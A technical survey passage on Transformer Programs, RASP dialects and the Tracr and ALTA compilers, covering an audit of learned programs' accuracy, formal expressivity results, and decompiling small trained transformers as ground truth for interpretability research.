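Friedman and colleagues scored their learned programs token by token. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published an audit in which they also scored complete answers and searched for inputs on which the programs fail. They trained 2,160 Transformer Programs for nine tasks, using 48 network sizes per task and five random starting points per size. The largest networks have four layers, each with 16 attention heads and 8 feed-forward blocks.

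The 48 sizes come from *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a 2024 reproduction in which Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues also added two tasks to the original seven. Both new tasks are to add two numbers of one or two digits each, and in one, a letter before each digit marks its place as a hint. Lee and colleagues first had to repair the code that generates the sums because it treated each whole answer as a single token and never gave the second number two digits.

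### Tokens and whole answers

Sequence accuracy is the share of answers without any mistake. The table gives both measures for the network Lee and colleagues selected on each task, and lists the tasks from lowest sequence accuracy to highest. For frequency ranking, which the previous section called most-frequent, they chose the network with the highest token accuracy.

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
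|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |

The addition program gets 75% of its tokens right but almost no sums entirely right. Each answer has three to five scored positions, so the program averages about one wrong token per answer, which is enough to make nearly every sum wrong if the mistakes are spread evenly.

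Some of the correct tokens are also weak evidence that the program is right. The output must be as long as the input, so the network fills the positions after the answer with a filler token. The scorer counts these positions too. For 19 + 22, the scored output is two digits and three fillers. One of the later addition programs answers 31 instead of 41. If its fillers are right, it still scores 80% on this example.

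Training on different examples helped with addition. With a new mix of one-digit and two-digit numbers, more data and slightly larger variables, sequence accuracy rose from 2.73% to 58.48%, and a larger network reached 76.30%. More data of the same kind didn't help with frequency ranking. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of requested examples from 20,000 to 50,000, average token accuracy fell from 82% to 69%.

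### Seven copies of 4

The histogram program has a perfect score on both measures but is still wrong. Its inputs are lists of one to seven values, each between 0 and 5. Given seven copies of 4, it should return 7 at every position, but it returns 6.

The counting itself works. In simplified form, the relevant code is as follows.

```
def matches(q_token, k_token):
    if q_token == "4":
        return k_token == "4"

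pattern = select(tokens, tokens, matches)
count   = aggregate_sum(pattern, ones)
```

Every position selects all seven 4s and adds up seven ones, so `count` is 7 at every position. But the classifier can only give answers that appeared in the training data, where the largest was 6.

Such a gap easily arises by chance. There are 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922 possible inputs, and only six of them consist of seven equal values. If all inputs were equally likely, a training set of 16,000 would contain none of those six about 75% of the time. A test set of 2,000 would contain none of them about 96% of the time, so a program with this fault can get a perfect score.

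To see how common such failures are, Lee and colleagues ran another network of the same size, trained from a different starting point, on all 335,922 inputs. It failed on 42. Six were the lists of seven equal values, and the other 36 were among the 216 inputs in which some value occurs exactly six times. The missing label can't explain those 36 failures, because 6 was on the list of possible answers.

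A random test would probably not have revealed any of this. The chance that 1,000 uniform draws miss all 42 inputs is

$$\left(1-\frac{42}{335{,}922}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.88.$$

A tester would need about 24,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting at least one. Thurnherr and Scheurer's checks on RASP programs also use 1,000 random inputs, so they have the same weakness. However, nothing about a program that counts with SelectorWidth would make it fail at seven in particular.

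Lee and colleagues then replaced 45% of the training examples with lists dominated by one value, most of which contained only that value. When they retrained the network from five starting points, all five new networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

The code of one of these networks shows that the repair did more than add a label. When the input is seven copies of 4, the count, 7, alone favours the answer 6 over the answer 7. A later step adds the counts at all matching positions, giving 7 × 7 = 49, and this sum shifts the score in favour of 7. The old programs computed the same sum, but retraining changed the weights the classifier gives it.

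The same remedy made sorting worse. The best sorting program also had a perfect test score, but it turns six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. Ordinary training from five starting points produced networks that failed on between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs, 11 on average. Replacing 45% of the examples with lists dominated by one value raised the average to 48. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repeated hard examples displaced other inputs from the training set. When they kept a full set of ordinary examples alongside the hard ones, one network had no failures, but the average was still 15. They had retrained about 30 sorting networks by then, so the one without failures may be partly due to luck.

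An exhaustive check covers only the input lengths that the tester runs. Oosterlaar and colleagues tested Transformer Programs on inputs longer than any in training, and accuracy was close to the training level only on the histogram task. A network that sorts every list of up to six values may therefore be using rules that fail on lists of seven.

### Searching for mistakes with a solver

Lee and colleagues found the first histogram failure with Z3, a solver that either finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints or proves that none exist. An existing tool translates a learned program into such constraints. For the histogram, each input token is an unknown, fixed rules determine the counts and classifier scores from the tokens, and the last constraint requires the highest-scoring answer to be wrong at some position. Any solution is then an input on which the program fails.

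The translation may contain mistakes, so Lee and colleagues ran the extracted Python code on every input the solver returned. If the code gave the right answer, they excluded that input and ran the solver again, up to 20 times. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the program is correct for that input length, provided the translation is faithful and the conditions describe the whole task. The conditions for frequency ranking are incomplete because they ignore the order of tokens with equal counts.

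Proofs take a long time. For a retrained double-histogram program, the solver needed 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to rule out mistakes at length seven. That length includes the start token, so the proof covers only the 46,656 possible lists of six values. At length eight, the solver hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no mistakes.

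For tasks this small, trying every input is better than using a solver. A solver should become useful when there are too many inputs to try, as in Dyck-2, where 15 brackets of two types can form about a billion sequences. The solver did find a mistake in the Dyck-2 program. After a closing bracket of the wrong type, the program correctly labels the sequence as broken, but at the next position it says the sequence could still be completed. Random testing finds such mistakes too, since about 4% of the program's answers in the sampled test were wrong. None of the failures in the audit seems to have required a solver.

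Six of the nine selected programs had at least one confirmed mistake. The other three, histogram, sorting and double histogram, had none after retraining. The reversal program reverses 99.79% of test lists correctly but turns [3, 1, 3] into [3, 3, 3].

Automatic proofs work better in a language designed for them. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) can check C-RASP programs for inputs of every length, because such a program is a short list of running counts and comparisons. The program for recognising balanced brackets counts the opening brackets so far, the closing brackets so far, and the positions at which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. It accepts if the first two counts are equal and the third is zero. Each count depends only on its previous value and the current position, so a checker can reason from one position to the next without fixing a maximum length.

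Jiang and colleagues used this checker to shorten programs. A random search generates a smaller program, the checker compares it with the original, and any input on which they differ becomes a new example for the search. With a limit of 300 seconds, this worked for 15 of 18 languages. Balanced brackets took 21 rounds, with 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of checking. Some checks will never finish, because no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of C-RASP programs. The method produces only programs, not networks, so by itself it adds nothing to a library of ground-truth transformers.

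### Accuracy lost when choices become discrete

A Transformer Program can lose much of its accuracy when its mixtures of variables are replaced by single choices. One addition network in the audit had a sequence accuracy of 90.50% after 71 of 500 passes through the data. The program that Lee and colleagues extracted from it at that point got 14.16% of the sums right.

The two figures come from different scorers. The first requires both the digits and the filler tokens to be correct, while the second checks only the digits. The second is easier to pass, so the difference in scoring can't explain the drop.

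If the temperature fell steadily from 3 to 0.01 over the whole run, it was still about 1.3 at that point, high enough for heads to read substantial mixtures. Training to the end gives later parts of the network time to adjust to single choices, but it recovered only part of the loss, and the same network finished at 56.12%.

Results for the double histogram varied even more. After a change in the training data, all five networks exceeded 99.89% accuracy at some point while their choices were still soft. After the move to discrete choices, four of the five were less accurate, and the final programs scored 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%.

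Anyone who builds a library from such networks has to keep the final discrete version, the only one the code describes. Friedman and colleagues call the extracted program functionally identical to this version. Lee and colleagues scored the soft network, the discrete network and the Python code separately rather than assume this. Their results don't all apply to the same version. For example, the exhaustive histogram check used the discrete networks, while the check of the double histogram at length eight used the Python code. With a few hundred thousand possible inputs, a library's builders could run the discrete network and the code on all of them and check whether the outputs agree.

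### Reading 2,000 lines of code

Lee and colleagues examined two programs for frequency ranking, one trained before and one after they changed the training data. The programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, including comments and blank lines but excluding the table of classifier scores. Both have the largest of the 48 network sizes, with 96 components each.

For example, on the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the first program returns [4, 4, 1] instead of the correct answer, [4, 3, 1]. One head correctly counts four 4s and passes that count to the first two answer positions. At the second position, the count enters the scores as follows:

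| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| The count of 4s | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Total | 7.3 | 14.4 |

Without the count, 3 would score slightly higher than 4. The count puts 4 well ahead, so the program repeats the 4. This explains why 4 beats 3, but not the whole mistake. The answer 1 scored 10.9, so the correct answer came only third. The table also doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the counting head, because later components read the same count and their contributions would change too.

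The second program returns [4, 1, 1] for the same input. Like the first, it counts correctly but gets the wrong answer from the count, this time the number of 3s. The answer 1 scores less than 0.005 points higher than a repeated 4, so a tiny difference in the weights would have reproduced the first program's mistake.

After all this work, Lee and colleagues could explain particular answers but could not say how either program ranks tokens in general. Oosterlaar and colleagues found the programs from their own reproduction too difficult to draw conclusions from. They also struggled with Friedman and colleagues' sorting program, which has only about 300 lines, though they add that they had little practice with RASP.

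A programmer can stop the code at any line in a debugger and look at the values. Friedman and colleagues emphasise this kind of readability, which is an advantage over an ordinary transformer. But a debugger follows one input at a time, so it doesn't help much in working out what the program does on all inputs.

### Wrong programs and tangled programs

A network that is wrong for its task may be a better test of interpretability methods than a correct one. The code of the first histogram program shows the failure on seven copies of 4 along with everything else the network does. An explanation that the network counts equal tokens covers most of the algorithm, but to cover all the behaviour that matters here, it must also include that the network can't give an answer above six. Researchers can tell that the shorter explanation is incomplete only because they have the code.

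For frequency ranking, the code may match the network exactly, but nobody can state the algorithm, so nobody can judge whether an explanation in words is right. The code is more useful for scoring circuit discovery, because it lists which variables each component reads. But many of the 96 components may each shift the scores a little, and the code doesn't show how large a shift a component needs to belong in the circuit. A researcher would have to choose a threshold, so the resulting circuit would have some of the same uncertainty as circuits that people find by hand.

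Correctness doesn't make a program easier to read. The double-histogram program that passed every check has 96 components, as do the two frequency-ranking programs. The histogram programs each have 16, whether or not they handle seven copies of 4 correctly.

Zhang and colleagues aim to recover an abstract program, which they distinguish from the faithful decompilation they attribute to Friedman and colleagues. They treat attention heads that fit neither of the two patterns they test for as noise, because these heads' effects are negligible or redundant. That is reasonable for describing the algorithm, but it doesn't settle whether a circuit discovery method should lose points for including a redundant head.

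Learned programs are tangled partly because of how researchers choose which network to keep. Lee and colleagues studied histogram networks with four layers, but Oosterlaar and colleagues reached 100% test accuracy on that task with the smallest network in their grid, which has one layer, two heads and two feed-forward blocks. They also reached 100% on sorting with a single layer. A library could keep the smallest network that passes an exhaustive check instead of the one with the best test score. This won't help with frequency ranking, where 19.1% is the highest sequence accuracy Lee and colleagues report before they changed the training data.

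## Which mechanisms RASP and its compiler cannot represent

A correct program for ranking tokens by frequency may exist, even though none of the networks in Lee and colleagues' audit learned to do this correctly. What a library can contain depends on which functions RASP can compute, which programs Tracr can compile, and which ways of computing a function can appear in the compiled network. Theorists have mostly studied which functions can be computed, but the ways of computing them matter more for testing interpretability methods.

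### What RASP and its dialects can compute

Taken literally, RASP can compute any function that a computer can, as long as the output is no longer than the input. Its element-wise operations accept any Python function, so a program can pack the whole input into one number and then compute the output from that number in Python. Suppose the tokens are digits from 1 to 9 and the input is [3, 1, 2]. A SequenceMap multiplies each token by 10 to the power of its index, which gives 3, 10 and 200. An Aggregate over all positions returns the average, 71, and multiplying by the length gives 213. Every position now holds the whole list as a single number, and one more SequenceMap can calculate any output from that number and return the element that belongs at each position.

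A real feed-forward layer can't do this for inputs of every length, because its size is fixed. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, also object that RASP's attention gives unselected positions a weight of exactly zero, whereas softmax gives every position some weight. Theorists have therefore defined dialects of RASP with fewer operations and proved which transformers match them. Most of the proofs are about recognising languages. A language here is a set of strings, and a program recognises it by accepting those strings and rejecting all others.

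In B-RASP, every value is true or false, and each position reads from a single other position, such as the nearest earlier one that meets some condition. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) shows that B-RASP matches transformers with this kind of attention. The star-free languages are those one can build from single letters by joining strings, combining sets and taking complements, without an operation for repeating any number of times. For example, the strings in which every a comes before every b form a star-free language, because they are the complement of the strings in which an a comes somewhere after a b.

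B-RASP can't keep a running count, because a head that reads one position can produce only a limited number of different vectors. With an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ letters, a position can hold at most

$$(|\Sigma|+1)^{2^k}-1$$

different vectors after $k$ layers. For two letters this is 2 at the start, 8 after one layer and 80 after two. The number grows with depth but not with the length of the input, so a long enough string has more possible counts than the network has vectors.

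C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced, is the language of running counts and comparisons from the previous section. It can also add and subtract counts. A C-RASP program can check whether every a comes before every b by counting the a's that have a b before them. In simplified notation, this program has three lines.

```
b_so_far = count(b)
late_a   = count(a and b_so_far >= 1)
accept   = (late_a == 0)
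```

Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer that works at any input length. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the start token and the first $i$ positions turns a count $c$ into $c/(i+1)$. Tracr has to convert such fractions back into whole numbers with a table, which limits the input length. C-RASP only compares counts, and counts at the same position have the same divisor, so comparing the fractions gives the same result. For example, if a string has three a's and two b's, the fractions at the fifth position are 3/6 and 2/6. Their construction also includes layer normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. It stores every value twice, once with each sign, so that the mean is always zero and the normalisation only rescales the numbers.

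They also proved a partial converse, that any transformer with fixed-precision numbers can be turned back into C-RASP. Jiang and colleagues list two languages that C-RASP can't express. One is PARITY, the strings with an even number of a's. The other is a flip-flop language, the strings whose last letter other than e is b. B-RASP can recognise the second, since the last position only has to attend to the nearest letter that isn't e, so neither dialect contains the other.

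| Strings to accept | B-RASP | C-RASP |
|---|---|---|
| Every a comes before every b | yes | yes |
| The last letter other than e is b | yes | no |
| More a's than b's | no | yes |
| Some a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | no | yes |
| An even number of a's | no | no |

S-RASP, by Strobl and colleagues, is for programs that return a sequence instead of a yes-or-no answer. It adds running totals to B-RASP. Transformers whose attention heads average equally over their highest-scoring positions can simulate it.

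*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* introduced RASP-L to capture the programs that a transformer can learn from short inputs and then apply to longer ones. RASP-L restricts arithmetic on positions. According to *ALTA*, it also excludes some programs on intuitive grounds, such as solving PARITY by adding up the ones and taking the remainder. The idea that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program exists is a conjecture, unlike the results on B-RASP and C-RASP. Later researchers restated the conjecture more precisely, using C-RASP instead of RASP-L.

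*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an apparent counterexample. C-RASP can express PARITY limited to strings with at most $k$ a's, for any $k$, but in experiments transformers fail to generalise to longer inputs even at $k = 50$. The paper attributes this to program size. The program for limited PARITY grows with $k$, and the paper's upper bound on the number of training strings is exponential in $k$. A program that only checks whether a string has more than $k$ a's grows with the logarithm of $k$, and the bound is polynomial in $k$.

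D-RASP, by Huang and colleagues, has the fewest restrictions on attention. Its heads use softmax with graded weights, and its variables are vectors of real numbers. Any transformer built like GPT-2 has an exact D-RASP equivalent if a linear operation can replace its layer normalisation, although the program can be exponentially larger than the network. Huang and colleagues also show that D-RASP programs that use no position information, round all results and use only certain weights can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

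### Why these limits disappear at a fixed length

Tracr can compile PARITY, although neither B-RASP nor C-RASP can express it.

```
is_a  = Select(tokens, "a", ==)
count = SelectorWidth(is_a)
even  = Map(count % 2 == 0)
```

With a maximum length of 10, the count has 11 possible values, so the last line becomes a table with 11 entries. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because they are about whether a single program works for inputs of every length, whereas Tracr builds a new table for each maximum length.

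The same is true of every other function. With a fixed vocabulary and maximum length, there are finitely many inputs, so a large enough table can list the right output for each. The limit is the size of the table, since six symbols at 20 positions already give about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ inputs.

A length limit also removes differences between dialects. Zetzsche and colleagues use C-RASP₊, a weaker version of C-RASP that matches fixed-precision transformers. For inputs of at most $n$ letters, they can rewrite any C-RASP program in C-RASP₊ without making it much larger. This works because every count lies between 0 and $n$, so the rewritten program can store it in binary and do the arithmetic with true/false operations.

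Dialects that can express the same functions can still need programs of very different sizes. In an example from Zetzsche and colleagues, the input is a string of 1,000 a's. A logic that can only refer to earlier positions, not count them, needs a formula nested 1,000 levels deep, which would become a transformer with 1,000 layers. One layer is enough if the logic can count them.

### What correct programs cost

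Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand for seven of the audit's tasks, using only the operations of a Transformer Program. Counting how often each token occurs takes one layer, reversing takes two and sorting takes three. The bracket tasks take six, more than any of the 2,160 networks in the audit had. They therefore also trained six-layer networks, but the best got only 97.55% of Dyck-1 sequences right, compared with 98.60% for a four-layer network. So a lack of depth doesn't seem to be the main reason training fails on this task.

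Their addition program needs $n+2$ layers for numbers with $n$ digits, because it moves carries one column per layer and uses two more layers to gather the digits and combine the results. Two digits that sum to 10 or more produce a carry, two that sum to 9 pass on any carry from the column to their right, and two that sum to 8 or less stop it. In 999 + 001, the carry from the last column travels through every column. For two-digit numbers the program needs four layers, as many as the deepest networks in the main audit had, yet the best of those networks got under 3% of sums right. The comparison isn't exact, since the handwritten program pads all numbers to the same width.

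Lee and colleagues don't claim that $n+2$ is the minimum. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't sum to 9. A head that reads the nearest position meeting a condition, as in B-RASP, could read that column in one step, however long the numbers are.

The program for frequency ranking has only two layers but a very large table. It counts every symbol, finds where each first occurs, and looks up the answer in the table, whose size grows roughly as $N^V$ for $N$ positions and $V$ symbols. With 8 positions, including the start token, and 6 symbols, the table has about 8⁶ = 262,144 entries. The task has 335,922 possible inputs at that size, so the program is hardly more compact than a list of all inputs with their answers. It is much more compact than such a list for longer inputs. With 20 positions and the same 6 symbols, the table would have about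 64 million entries, far fewer than the number of possible inputs.

Much of this overhead arises because Transformer Programs let each query value match only one key value, whereas a Tracr selector can use any comparison between two values. For lists of up to seven elements, a RASP program could combine each element's count, its index and whether it is the first of its kind into one variable with 8 × 7 × 2 = 112 values. A single Select can then find, for each first occurrence, which other first occurrences rank ahead of it. SelectorWidth counts them, and the count is the element's position in the output.

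### Mechanisms that compiled networks lack

Trained transformers may use mechanisms that never appear in a Tracr library, even when the trained and compiled networks compute the same function. The table lists five of these mechanisms and the reason each is absent. *Tracr* discusses the first two reasons, and the other three follow from how the compiler works.

| Missing mechanism | What excludes it | What would bring it in |
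|---|---|---|
| Graded attention | RASP | a dialect with graded selectors, such as D-RASP |
| Features that share directions | Tracr | a different layout of the residual stream |
| Duplicate or backup components | the choice of programs | programs that compute the same fact several times |
| Components that serve several tasks | the choice of programs | programs that do more than one task |
| Stored facts | mostly the choice of programs | larger lookup tables, or a compiler with smaller ones |

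RASP cannot express graded attention directly, because a selector gives equal weight to every position it selects. A trained head might put 70% of its weight on one position and 30% on another. A RASP program can calculate the same result by fetching the two values with separate heads and adding them in those proportions, but this takes three components instead of one. The architecture of compiled networks does allow graded weights, since their heads use ordinary softmax.

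RASP programs also return a single token at each position, whereas a language model gives every possible token a probability. Components in real circuits often work by raising or lowering some of these probabilities, and RASP has no equivalent. Learned Transformer Programs use hard attention, but they come closer because their classifier adds up scores for each possible answer.

Trained networks seem to represent more features than their residual stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. RASP doesn't rule this out, but Tracr does, because it keeps all variables at right angles to each other. Tracr also aligns each direction with a single coordinate of the residual stream, so an interpretability tool could succeed just by reading coordinates one at a time. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the whole space to prevent this, but rotation doesn't create superposition because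 the variables stay at right angles.

**Duplicate and backup components.** A programmer can easily build redundancy into a compiled network. For example, the program could compute a yes/no fact three times, store each copy as 0 or 1, and test whether their sum is at least 2. Changing any one copy then has no effect on the output, so a discovery method that changes one component at a time would miss all three, although the program uses them. This would be a useful test, but a programmer who only wants to solve the task has no reason to write the same line three times.

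Redundancy is harder to build for variables with more than two values. Tracr normally stores such variables in the categorical encoding, and its lookup tables return output only for combinations of listed values. If a researcher sets all of one variable's directions to zero, no table entry matches and the block returns nothing, even if a second copy of the variable is intact.

**Components that serve several tasks.** Each network in a library usually does one task, so none of its parts can be shared between tasks. A program could instead take an instruction, such as "reverse" or "shift", as its first token. Every position would read the instruction, and an element-wise operation would compute which position to copy from. A single head could then do the copying for both tasks. Tracr still limits sharing within a program, because it compiles each Aggregate into a separate head, even when two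 of them use the same selector.

A compiled network can store some facts, but Tracr's tables make a large collection impractical. A Map from countries to their capitals is valid RASP, and Tracr compiles it into a table with one entry per token. For two-token names such as New Zealand, a SequenceMap needs a hidden unit for every possible pair of tokens. With 1,000 possible tokens, that is a million hidden units, even if only 200 of the pairs are names.

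### Tracr's compression experiment

Lindner and colleagues tried to add superposition after compilation. They trained one matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer directions, and every component reads and writes through it. All other weights stayed fixed. Training minimised the sum of two errors,

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + L_{\text{layers}},$$

where the first compares the final outputs of the compressed and original networks and the second compares their outputs after each layer. Each run took between one and four hours on two processor cores.

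The first test used the program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 directions, and the compressed network worked just as well with fewer. It dropped the directions for a, b and c, which the program never needs to tell apart, and mostly kept separate directions for the variables that matter most. The position codes shared directions, as did two variables with nearly the same content: the input's own code for x and the mark that the first feed-forward layer computes from it. Other researchers had found this kind of sharing, called superposition, in much smaller networks, but here the program made it possible to identify every feature.

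The second test, on the program that sorts distinct numbers, went less well. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs differed clearly from the original's. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each element's target position. The compiled network stores this variable in the categorical encoding, with one direction per position, but the compressed network appeared to store it as a number along a single direction. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the compressed network exactly, even though training had penalised differences in the outputs of every layer.

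Compression made the storage more realistic but the ground truth somewhat less reliable. It couldn't add backup heads or graded selectors to the program, because the components stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues instead used strict interchange intervention training, which trains an ordinary-looking transformer to follow a given circuit.

### ALTA, a compiler with loops

In *ALTA*, Shaw and colleagues remove two of Tracr's limits, the lack of loops and the size of its tables. An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads and one element-wise function, and the compiled network applies the same heads and function in every layer. Their sequential program for PARITY carries a running result one position further per layer. On [1, 0, 1] it produces [1, 1, 0] after two layers, and the final 0 means the number of ones is even. The version with relative positions uses the same weights for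 inputs of any length, but longer inputs need more layers. Their addition program also works for numbers of any length and takes $n+2$ layers, as Lee and colleagues' does.

To keep tables small, ALTA stores the element-wise function as a list of rules. Each rule includes only the variables it depends on, and a variable keeps its value if no rule applies. For the two-token names above, 200 rules would replace the million table entries. The largest example is a program for SCAN, a benchmark in which commands such as "jump twice" must be translated into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units per layer. It does need up to 512 layers, because the program first parses the command and then writes out the actions in many small steps. The same heads do both the parsing and the writing, so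 ALTA networks do contain components that serve several purposes.

ALTA is stricter than Tracr in how it selects positions. An ALTA head can only test whether two values are equal or whether a value belongs to a set. To select positions with smaller numbers, the program first has to compute, at each position, the set of numbers smaller than the one there. If a head that moves categorical values selects no position or several, the result is undefined, and ALTA's interpreter stops with an error when a later step uses it. In Tracr, the compiled network can instead give wrong answers without an error.

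ALTA still lacks most of the other mechanisms that RASP can't represent. Its attention is all-or-nothing, every categorical value has its own direction, and programs can't express probabilities. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* introduces PSL, a language that is Turing-universal, meaning it can compute anything a computer can, given enough steps and memory. But PSL compiles into transformers with discrete attention, so it doesn't allow graded attention weights either.

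Shaw and colleagues also compared their PARITY programs with several kinds of transformer trained on inputs of up to 20 bits and tested on inputs of 21 to 40 bits. The trained transformers handled some longer inputs but failed when an input had more ones than any training example. A program that adds up the ones and looks up whether the total is odd or even fails in the same way if its table covers only the totals seen in training. With only the rules the training data require, this counting program has 31 rules and the sequential program has 7, but the counting program finishes in a single layer. The trained transformers therefore behaved like the program with fewer layers, even though it has more rules.

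## Whether ordinarily trained transformers run RASP-like programs

An interpretability method that works on a library of RASP programs is more likely to work on other transformers if those transformers compute in a similar way. The theory in the previous section shows that transformers can run such programs, but not that ordinary training produces them. Huang and colleagues looked for such programs directly by training small transformers in the usual way, rewriting each one as a program in D-RASP, the dialect with graded attention, and removing every part the network could do without.

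### Rewriting a network exactly

The rewriting works because the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, the vector at each position is the token's encoding plus the position's encoding. An attention head multiplies a query by a key, and each has these two parts, so the head's score is a sum of four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. D-RASP gives each product its own Select. The head's output splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, and each gets its own Aggregate. The feed-forward layer becomes an element-wise operation. At the end, every variable adds its own scores to the possible outputs. A network with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program.

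These lines are easier to read than the original weights. The Select that compares tokens with tokens uses a table made by multiplying the network's embedding, query and key matrices. The table has one entry for each pair of tokens, so a reader can look up how strongly a 4 attends to a 9, however wide the residual stream is.

As the previous section mentioned, the match is exact if layer normalisation is linear. In a normal transformer, layer normalisation isn't linear, because it divides each vector by that vector's standard deviation. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a learned constant and check whether the network still behaves the same. Baroni and colleagues had found in 2025 that fine-tuning can adapt trained language models to this change with little loss.

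The exact program grows very quickly with depth. If there are $n$ variables before a layer, each head needs up to $n^2$ Selects, one for each pair of variables, and $n$ Aggregates. With four heads, the Aggregates raise the number of variables from $n$ to $5n$. Huang and colleagues also try to split each feed-forward layer into separate functions of single variables, which doubles the number to $10n$. Each layer therefore multiplies the variables by 10 and the Selects by about 100.

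| Layer (four heads) | Variables before the layer | Lines the layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 34 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |

After the fourth layer there are 20,000 variables, and each has a line for its output scores. The program has 16,201,616 lines, including two closing lines. The program for a network with only the first of these layers has 56 lines.

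### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out all 16 million lines by pruning in three stages. They first prune the connections between whole heads and layers, where cutting one connection removes every path through it. They then expand only the remaining connections into separate paths and prune those. Finally, they do the same with the individual Selects.

To choose the cuts, they put a gate on each connection and train all the gates together. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about it. Training minimises

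$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected number of open gates}),$$

where the first term measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program that matches less well. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. An input counts as a match only if program and network make the same prediction at every scored position. The comparison is with the network and not with the correct answer, so the program has to reproduce the network's mistakes as well.

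One of their tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. They trained a one-layer and a four-layer network on it. As calculated above, the exact programs for these networks have 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which average the tokens over the whole input, use the averages as scores, and predict the letter with the highest score.

The last step is to replace learned tables and functions with named ones, such as "the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34% of the Selects in the published programs, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the feed-forward operations. A person has to interpret the rest from plots. Naming the operations left the average match accuracy at 95%, but some programs lost accuracy. One program, which takes three interleaved majority votes, fell from 92% to 80%, below the threshold Huang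 and colleagues set for success.

### A recovered sorting program

One single-layer, single-head network learned to sort lists of distinct numbers. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, it writes 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker, one token at a time. The recovered program has five lines in slightly simplified notation.

```
s1         = select(tokens, tokens, table)
a1         = aggregate(s1, tokens)
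new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(new_a1)
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the network has just written the 4.

1. The first line scores all tokens so far. The learned table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and lower scores to numbers further above it. So 9 scores highest, followed by 10 and 15.
2. The second line averages the tokens with these weights. The result has one entry for each possible token, and the entry for 9 is the largest.
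3. The third line is the feed-forward layer, which keeps the largest entry and suppresses the others.
4. The fourth line passes the entries on as output scores.
5. The fifth line turns the scores into probabilities, and the network writes 9.

At the separator, the table favours the smallest number, which starts the list. At 15 there is no larger number, so attention spreads over many tokens, which makes the third line favour the end marker. The program agrees with the network on 90% of inputs.

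The recovered program differs from the sorting algorithm in the first section, which counts the smaller elements and moves everything at once. The recovered program also depends on graded attention, whereas a Tracr selector would give 9, 10 and 15 equal weight. So it is RASP-like, but a compiled library can't contain it in this form.

Other recovered programs are more like those already in a library. The network that copies lists of distinct tokens uses an induction head, as Friedman and colleagues' network did. For brackets nested at most 4 deep, the program averages over all tokens with equal weight and compares the shares of opening and closing brackets. But for maximum depths of 2 and 12, the heads weight the two kinds of bracket differently, and the programs are more complicated.

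### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, using inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The networks resemble GPT-2 but have one, two or four layers, one to four heads per layer, and a residual stream of 16 to 256 dimensions. They count a network as generalising if it gets at least 90% of the inputs with 101 to 150 tokens completely right. The table includes the network that generalised best on each task.

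| Tasks | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which the transformers did not generalise were PARITY, binary addition, and copying random strings of two symbols. One of the five languages on which they generalised but could not be decompiled is a flip-flop language. C-RASP can't express this language, so the failure to decompile is consistent with the theory. The theory does not account for the failure on brackets nested at most three deep, since the method worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12.

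The split is less clear when networks are trained again from other random starting points. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On sorting, all ten generalised and could be decompiled. On counting from one number up to another, only one of the ten generalised, so the table above shows a favourable selection. On copying lists in which every pair of neighbours is unique, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved majority votes, none generalised, but two could be decompiled.

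### How direct the evidence is

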